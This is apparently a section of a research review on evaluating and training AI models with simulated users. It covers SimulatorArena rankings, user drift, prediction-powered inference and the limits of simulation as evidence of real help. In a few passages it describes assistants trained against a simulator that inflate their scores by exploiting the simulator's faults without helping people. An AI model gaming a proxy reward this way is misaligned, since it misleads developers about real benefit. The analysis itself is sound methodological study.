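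SimulatorArena has the advantage that users rated their own conversations. Dou and colleagues paid 107 people $20 an hour to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, which tutored them in maths or helped them write documents such as emails and blog posts. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average, and participants rated each one from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the users in new conversations, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

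The researchers divided each task's results into 27 groups, one for each combination of the nine assistants with three difficulty levels or document types. They used Spearman's correlation to compare the order of the groups under simulated and human ratings. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With a role-play prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. With user profiles, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70. The best profile for tutoring described only how the person interacted, while the best one for writing also covered their preferences and writing style.

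Some of the remaining disagreement came from the rater, GPT-4o. Its ratings of the real conversations had a correlation with participants' ratings of 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing, so even a perfect simulator would probably not have reached a correlation of 1. The simulated conversations cost about $0.10 each, compared with $5.33 for a human tutoring conversation and $6.50 for a writing one.

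This is good evidence that information about real users can improve a simulator, but the test favoured the simulator. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation the simulator was meant to reproduce. A tutoring profile could, for example, record that the user kept asking for clarification. The user may do this habitually, or the assistant may have explained things badly. If the assistant was at fault, the profile gave the simulator information about the assistant's performance that a developer testing a new assistant wouldn't have.

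The correlations are also weak evidence that the simulator can rank assistants of similar quality. In the writing task, participants gave similar ratings to every assistant except the two Phi-3 models, small models from Microsoft. A simulator that put the six Phi-3 groups last, as people did, and ordered the other 21 at random would have an average correlation of about 0.52, close to the 0.55 for the role-play prompt. The correlation was higher with the profiles, at 0.70, but that doesn't mean the simulator could reliably order the best assistants.

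*GAUGE* (2026) found a similar problem when comparing automated ratings with verified task success. Across 25 agents, the rank correlation was 0.94 with one simulated user and 0.93 with another. Among the top 11 agents, it was only 0.51 with the second simulated user. These comparisons don't involve people, but they show that the correlation can be high across a wide range of agents and much weaker among the best ones. Agreement is therefore likely to be weak when comparing neighbouring versions of a model.

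Dou and colleagues also used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants. GPT-5 received the highest rating for its tutoring conversations, at 8.89, followed by GPT-4.1 at 8.87 and GPT-4o at 8.84. The test used 50 maths problems and had no human ratings for the newer models, so the results can't show that people would notice these differences or rank the three models in the same order.

A simulator might also produce better ratings if it learned from human reactions. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that when simulators rated the human conversations in SimulatorArena, the trained simulators' ratings correlated better with participants' ratings than the prompted simulators' did. This shows an improvement in judging assistants, but the conversations were ones people had already held, so it doesn't test whether the simulators' own conversations lead to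 the right ranking.

### Training against a simulated user

Researchers can also judge a simulator by what an assistant learns from it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then tested those copies with people. The assistant was a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and the simulators were all based on a 14-billion-parameter version.

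One simulator had only a prompt telling it to play a user with a certain goal. Another was trained on people's messages to ChatGPT, much as UserLM was. The reward came from two language models that judged each complete conversation. The researchers kept the starting assistant, the judges and the training method the same, so differences between the trained assistants should come from the simulators.

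They then recruited 283 people on Prolific to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each turn, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred. The conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant, with ties split | 95% confidence interval |
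|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the simulator based on human messages, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the simulator based on human messages, against the one trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training the assistant against the role-playing simulator raised its score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the same simulator supplied the test conversations. The score rose less, from 60.9 to 72.9, with the simulator based on human messages, and there was no detectable improvement with people.

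The role-player also scored the two trained assistants almost equally, giving 88.5 to the one trained against it and 88.7 to the one trained with human messages, although people preferred the second. The simulator based on human messages scored them almost 10 points apart, at 72.9 and 82.5. In this case, testing each assistant with a simulator it hadn't trained against would have given a useful warning, though a less useful one if the simulators had shared the same faults.

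Suh and colleagues also tried two ways to improve the role-player. On WildBench, an automated benchmark based on real conversations, starting conversations with real users' messages raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original from 55.4% to 59.9%, and giving the role-player personas raised it to 61.3%. Training with human messages raised it to 68.4%. Using a stronger model for the role-player brought no significant further gain. The largest simulator based on human messages raised the win rate to 75.0%. The researchers did not test these additional versions with participants.

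The 58.1% result is a modest improvement for a small assistant. Larger models may gain less from this training because they already handle many conversations better, or they may learn more from it. In the study, people used the assistants only for writing tasks. On WildBench, the two trained assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on responding to the user.

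The outcome was which reply participants preferred, and they gave reasons such as a more natural tone, clearer organisation or a longer draft. Like the votes in Copilot Arena, these choices don't measure how much an assistant helped.

The finding also doesn't rule out training with a prompted simulator. CollabLLM used one, and its trained model still did better with people than the original model did. The different result could be due to CollabLLM's larger assistant, its forward-looking reward or its simulator's vague opening requests.

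## Whether a simulated person can show that people are helped

Simulated users will probably become more like people, and some of the measured gaps may close. But one objection would remain even if nobody could tell a simulated user's messages from a person's:

1. An assistant helps someone only if that person achieves, knows or can do more because of it.
2. A simulated user doesn't come to achieve, know or be able to do more.
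3. An assistant's success with simulated users is therefore at most indirect evidence that it helps people.

This argument defines help in the same way as uplift, so a doctor's excellent advice doesn't help a patient who ignores it. That may seem too strict, but the advice is still good, and a laboratory can judge the quality of advice without any user, real or simulated.

The claim that simulated users don't change is easier to dispute. A simulated user's responses depend on what the assistant has told it, so researchers could quiz it before and after a conversation and measure the improvement. But the first score partly reflects role-play. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, GPT-4o played the patients, although it could usually name a relevant condition when given the scenarios directly. A simulated patient that can't name the condition before the consultation may just be following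 an instruction to play a layperson.

A developer could build the simulator from a model that actually lacks the knowledge, and update that model after each conversation so that it retained what the assistant taught it. The simulated user would then really change, but the laboratory would still need evidence that people change in the same way.

Indirect evidence can still be strong. A crash-test dummy can't be injured, but car makers learn a lot from the forces its sensors record because researchers have linked those forces to injuries in people. Simulation can also be useful, but a laboratory has to establish how simulated results relate to human ones, which is easier for some outcomes than for others.

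### Outcomes that exist only in people

When a simulated customer books a flight, the test software can check a practice database for the booking, and a real person's booking would leave the same record. To predict how often people would complete the booking, the simulated customer has to supply facts and react to mistakes about as people do, though it doesn't have to learn anything or save any time.

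Many other benefits have no such record. The measures Kulveit and colleagues propose for teams of people and AI include learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance on the AI and a sense of control.

| Outcome | What a simulated run can record | What researchers still need from people |
|---|---|---|
| Completed booking | Whether the right booking is in the database | Evidence that people supply facts and react to errors in similar ways |
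| Time saved | Number of turns and length of replies | Time spent reading, thinking and typing, and time for the task without AI |
| Learning | Answers from a model playing a student | Results on a test that students take without the assistant |
| Warranted trust | How often the simulator accepts right and wrong answers | How often people do, preferably with something at stake |
| Retained skill | Nothing comparable | Unassisted work weeks or months later |

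Simulated conversations can mislead even about time, which seems easy to simulate. Suppose assistant A needs eight turns to solve a problem and writes 60 words per reply, while assistant B needs five turns and writes 400. B looks faster by number of turns, but a person who reads 240 words a minute and spends half a minute writing each message would need about 6 minutes with A and 11 with B.

Researchers could still use a model to predict outcomes that exist only in people. For example, they could train it on records of tutoring sessions and students' later test results, have it forecast test results after new sessions, and check those forecasts against real students' results. Asking a simulated student whether it has learned something provides no such check.

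### When the assistant and the simulator share knowledge

A simulated user may understand an assistant because both are language models trained on much of the same text. In the telephone tasks described earlier, the simulated customer reinserts a SIM card with a single tool call, but a person may not know what a SIM card is or may not have the pin that opens the tray.

In an invented example, an assistant gives 100 explanations, and 20 of them contain a mistake. People misunderstand 30 of the explanations and notice 10 of the mistakes. A simulator built from the assistant's own model misunderstands only 2 explanations, because it uses technical terms the way the assistant does. It notices only 2 of the mistakes, because it has learned the same falsehoods as the assistant. The simulation misses 28 misunderstandings, which makes the assistant look better than it is. It also misses 8 cases in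 which people would have corrected a mistake, which makes the assistant look worse.

Using a simulator from another company should reduce this problem, but companies train their models on overlapping text and for similar behaviour. Zhou and colleagues write that agreement between several simulators can increase confidence that a result doesn't depend on one model or prompt, but can't replace a check with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators they tested erred in the same direction, so simulators can agree with each other and still be wrong about people.

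### When developers optimise against a simulator

Choosing the assistant that scores best with a simulator also favours assistants whose scores are inflated by the simulator's errors. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of an assistant, and both their real benefits and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the benefits and errors follow independent bell curves, the winning version will be about 5.3 points above average in simulation but only about 2.6 points above average with people, because half of its apparent lead comes from the simulator's errors.

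Reinforcement learning can make this worse. Suh and colleagues found that training an assistant against a role-playing simulator raised its score with that simulator without making people prefer it. They note that most people who train assistants this way also test them with the same simulator, a test that can't reveal the problem.

A simulator trained on real conversations has a related weakness. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, so its data contained no reactions to habits that a new assistant might develop in training. To check whether this mattered, the researchers built a second simulator from later conversations with different assistants. When tested with it, the assistant trained on the earlier human messages scored 82.8 out of 100, and the best assistant trained with a role-player scored 76.8. This suggests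 that the improvement didn't depend on one simulator's quirks, although the same language models judged the conversations in both training and this test.

Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation from a real one and continuing it for only a few turns, or retraining the simulator as the assistant changes. Retraining requires new conversations with people. The risk that the assistant will exploit the simulator's faults is greater when the simulator also supplies the reward, as in one of the training methods in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, because the assistant can then exploit faults in its ratings as well as in its messages.

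### The illusion of intervention

Even a simulator that nobody has optimised against can produce an unfair comparison between two assistants. In a trial with people, random assignment gives each assistant a similar mix of users, and talking to an assistant can't change a user's age or past. In a simulation, the prompt specifies only a few facts about the user, and the language model fills in the rest based on the prompt and the conversation so far, including the assistant's messages, so the two assistants can end up with different kinds of users.

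Lin, Yun and colleagues call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They imagine a test of two health coaches in which each simulated user is a 30-year-old man. If one coach discusses exercise in technical language, the model simulating the user may start writing as a serious athlete would. If the other speaks in general terms, the model may write as a less active man. The two simulated men began with the same description but ended up as different people, so if one reports more satisfaction, his coach may have been better or he may just be easier to please.

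In symbols, let a be the assistant, x the type of person and Y the outcome. A randomised trial estimates

Σ E[Y | a, x] × P(x)

for each assistant, where P(x) is the share of each type among the users. A simulation estimates

Σ E[Y | a, x] × P(x | a)

where the mix of types depends on the assistant. The following invented numbers show how this can reverse a result. Half of the real users are athletes, and athletes are harder to please. The technical coach satisfies 10 percentage points more of both types.

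| | Technical coach | Plain-spoken coach |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes who are satisfied | 50% | 40% |
| Inactive people who are satisfied | 80% | 70% |
| Share of athletes in a trial with people | 50% | 50% |
| Satisfied overall in the trial | 65% | 55% |
| Share of athletes the model implies in simulation | 80% | 20% |
| Satisfied overall in simulation | 56% | 64% |

The technical coach wins by 10 points with people and loses by 8 in simulation, although the simulator perfectly predicts how each type of user reacts. The 18-point error comes entirely from the change in who the users are. Simulating a million users would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Showing both coaches to the same persona wouldn't fix the error, because the persona's unstated traits can still change between the two conversations.

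Researchers can look for drift by asking about something that the assistant can't have changed, which statisticians call a negative control outcome. In this example, they could ask each simulated user whether he was an athlete before the conversation. They would then calculate half the sum of the differences between the two sets of answers:

½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6

A value of 0 means that the answers have the same distribution, and 1 means that they don't overlap at all.

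Lin and colleagues tried this with six language models. In one experiment, simulated users with a stated age and sex asked an assistant for a book or film. The researchers told the assistant to discuss one title favourably in one condition and unfavourably in the other. After several turns, they asked how likely the user was to read or watch it. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked about the user's race, citizenship and politics, and whether the user had already heard of the title. For most models, they ran 30 trials with each of 100 simulated users.

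The answers to these background questions differed substantially between conditions, though the size of the difference varied by model. In the film test, two of the smallest and oldest models showed very little drift. Lin and colleagues think better models may drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from a conversation. If so, a more capable simulator could give a less fair comparison.

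The evidence that drift exists is stronger than the evidence that it affects real decisions. Even without drift, two sets of 30 answers about an evenly split yes-or-no trait would differ by about 0.10 on average, by chance. The assistants also had opposite instructions, whereas two versions of a product usually differ less. The experiments involved only simulated users, so they can't show how closely the simulated effects match the effects on people. Drift is probably a smaller problem in a test like τ-bench, where the hidden instruction specifies most of what matters to the outcome.

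To reduce drift, the researchers asked simulated users in both conditions about further traits, picked one user's answers at random, and added those answers to the starting description for both conditions. In the coaching example, stating that the man is an athlete would make the comparison fair for athletes. Adding answers to questions related to the topic usually reduced drift, but adding general facts such as income and education sometimes increased it at first. One model's drift hardly changed in the conversation tests.

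### Replies in defence of simulation

A laboratory can use an imperfect simulator if it is good enough for the particular decision. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) argues that simulated users make experiments cheap and repeatable and save real users' time, but concedes that a perfect simulator would probably be as hard to build as artificial general intelligence.

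One defence of simulated users is that every test uses a stand-in. People paid on Prolific to return an imaginary kettle aren't real customers, and an exam mark isn't the same as knowledge. If researchers accept these substitutes, they could accept simulated users too. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects simulation in principle. But participants in an artificial task still read at a real person's speed and misunderstand things as real people do, so they are usually a closer substitute for customers than a model is. Any substitute also needs evidence that it tracks the outcome researchers want to measure.

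*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines what would count as enough evidence that simulated answers can stand in for people's. It describes a common practice in which researchers show that the two match in some studies, then use simulated answers alone in related ones. This is safe only under two conditions.

The test scenarios must not appear in the model's training data. Otherwise, the model may match people's answers because it has memorised the published results, and do worse on new scenarios. Developers of the strongest models rarely publish their training data, so this is hard to check. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that avoids the problem when researchers only need to make claims about a fixed set of scenarios. The researchers list every scenario in the set and test a random sample with people. A company with 2,000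 customer-service tasks could give a random 100 to participants and estimate the simulator's accuracy on all 2,000, even if the model had memorised some.

The simulator's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the study compares. Otherwise, as in the earlier example of two assistants, the simulator can get the comparison wrong even when its average is right. High accuracy doesn't rule this out. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but an analysis based on those labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

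Researchers need human results for a comparison to show that the simulation's errors are unrelated to it, and with those results they hardly need the simulation. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider simply substituting simulated participants for people unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis, but accept it for exploration. By this standard, a company could use simulated users to choose which assistant to test next, but not to claim that an assistant helps people.

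Simulation is more reliable when developers use it to find failures before people encounter them. If an assistant tells a simulated patient to take a dangerous dose, a pharmacist can recognise the danger from the transcript, even though nobody was ill. This works if someone can verify the failure independently and a real person could plausibly have written the messages that led to it. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence. If 500 simulated conversations contain no dangerous advice, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 0.6%, but that limit applies only to conversations like the simulated ones.

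The remaining defence is that a biased simulator may still rank assistants correctly. This requires the bias to differ between the assistants by less than their real results do. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) turns this into a formula for the number of simulated responses needed to replace n human ones:

N = n × v / (1 − |b/Δ|)²

Here Δ is the real difference between the conditions, b is the simulator's bias in estimating it, and v is the variance of simulated responses divided by that of human ones. In one of the paper's examples, n is 100 per condition, Δ is 0.06, b is 0.002 and v is 1.15, so 123 simulated responses are enough. If b were 0.03, it would take 460. If b were 0.06, the bias could cancel the whole difference, and no number of responses would be enough.

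In this example, estimating b and v took 500 pairs of human and simulated responses, while the study that the simulation would replace needed only 200 people. Simulating participants therefore saves money only if the same estimates hold for several later studies.

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tested the ranking defence against real decisions at Amazon. They repeated 67 past comparisons of marketing material with 1,000 simulated customers each, basing every simulated customer on the profile of a real customer in the original test. The simulator received both versions and predicted whether the customer would click.

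The simulation picked the same winner as the real test about 70% of the time. Always predicting that the new version would win would have been right 57% of the time, and Hut and Masoero estimate that repeating the real test would give the same winner only 69% of the time. The simulation's result has a standard error of 6 points, so they don't consider it clear evidence of predictive skill. When they sorted the results into launch, harmful and inconclusive, the simulation agreed with the real test in 41% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing.

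The simulated customers also reacted too strongly, and the average error in the predicted effects was several times as large as the typical real effect. On 16 of the tests, Hut and Masoero corrected the simulator with data on how customers had behaved before the experiment, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 77. But predicting the size of small effects more accurately does not necessarily mean that the simulator will pick the right winner.

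These were mostly small differences between advertisements, so a simulator might do better with assistants that differ a lot. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of other experiments that supports this. Simulation got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. The ranking defence is therefore most convincing for large differences, which also take the fewest human participants to detect.

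Simulations can also fail to screen out changes that don't help. Hullman and colleagues report that in simulations of 156 published studies, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none. Suppose a team uses such a simulation to screen 100 changes, 20 of which help. At those rates, the team would approve about 16 of the 20 useful changes and 66 of the 80 others. About 20% of the approved changes would be useful, the same share as before the screening. Actual results may be better, because these are the highest rates reported and some of the human studies probably missed real effects.

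Screening can also be unfair. Hut and Masoero warn that it may discard changes that would help customers whom the simulator represents poorly, before anyone measures the benefit.

### Correcting simulated results with human ones

Laboratories don't have to choose between a small human study and a large simulated one. In prediction-powered inference, researchers use the human results to correct the simulated ones. The method is closely related to control variates, an older statistical technique, and works as follows:

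1. Recruit n people, have them use the assistant, and measure the outcome.
2. Simulate the same n cases, using only information available before each person's session.
3. Simulate N more cases from the same population, without recruiting anyone for them.
4. Compare the two simulated averages to see whether the n cases were unusually easy or hard, and adjust the human average accordingly.

The estimate is

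human average − w × (simulated average for the n cases − simulated average for the N cases)

where w determines how much weight to give the simulation. Suppose 60% of 100 people succeed, while the simulator predicts 75% for the same cases and 72% for 10,000 others. The 100 cases appear slightly easier than average. With w at 0.5, the estimate is 60 − 0.5 × (75 − 72), or 58.5%. The simulator's 15-point optimism doesn't enter the result, because it affects both simulated averages.

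To compare two assistants, researchers do this for each one and subtract one estimate from the other. User drift no longer biases the comparison, because each correction uses simulated conversations with only one assistant. The outcome can be something that no simulated user has, such as a person's unassisted test score a month later, because the simulator only has to produce a number that correlates with it. This answers the objection from the meaning of help, because people supply the evidence of help and the simulation makes the estimate more precise.

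How much more precise depends on r, the correlation between human and simulated outcomes across individual cases. If people's outcomes have variance s², and researchers choose the best value of w, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(s²/n) × (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

Without the simulation it would be s²/n. The table shows how many people 100 participants are worth:

| Correlation r | 100 extra simulated cases | 1,000 extra cases | Unlimited extra cases |
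|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 147 | 239 | 278 |

Adding more simulated users soon makes little difference. *MatrAIx* (2026) offers 8.3 billion descriptions of users, some invented and some based on real people. If simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.5, adding 1,000 simulated users to a study with 100 participants would make it as informative as one with 129 participants. Adding all 8.3 billion would only raise that to 133.

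People's inconsistency also limits r. If the same person's results on two similar occasions correlate at 0.5, even a perfect prediction of that person's average result would correlate at only about 0.71 with any single result. In that case, predictions could at most make 100 participants as informative as 200.

So far the gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. In two large surveys, the gain was at most 14%. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a better result from a related method, which uses a model's predictions much as METR used programmers' time forecasts. In one setting, the gain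 was comparable to recruiting nearly 50% more people. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to A/B tests, also to reduce, rather than eliminate, the need for human participants.

Such reductions in sample size can still matter. In the earlier calculation, detecting a 5-point difference between two assistants required about 1,570 people per group. With many simulated cases, it would require about 1,180 at a correlation of 0.5 and 565 at 0.8. The rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.77 in SimulatorArena don't show that a laboratory could expect the larger reduction, because they were calculated from averages over groups of conversations, which are much less noisy than individual results.

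The correction also depends on how researchers choose the cases. The n people and the N simulated cases must come from the same population of users and tasks, or the researchers must know how to reweight them. If the participants are students and the simulated cases represent pensioners, the method will treat the difference between the groups as chance variation. The cases must be independent, and the simulator must be the same in both sets and must not have been trained on the participants' results. The corrected estimate then applies to the population the participants represent, which may not be the company's customers.

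Researchers also need enough participants to estimate r and w. If they estimate r at 0.5 from 100 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.63, so the corrected result could be as precise as one from anywhere between 113 and 167 people. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data for a stable correction would be just as happy using that data alone. They often would be if the effect is large, but the extra precision may justify the work if the effect is small and important.

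A laboratory can't measure r once and keep using it, because the correlation depends on the assistant, the users and the task as well as the simulator. A new assistant might ask questions that the simulated user answers easily but people don't, and new users might fail for reasons that the simulator doesn't represent. Suppose a laboratory sets w for a correlation of 0.8, but the correlation with the next assistant is only 0.3. If human and simulated outcomes vary equally and N is very large, the variance of the estimate is (s²/n) × (1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8²), or 1.16 times what it would be without the simulation. The laboratory's 100 participants then give only as much precision as 86 would without the simulation. If the laboratory also calculates its margin of error from the old correlation, that margin will be little more than half as wide as it should be.
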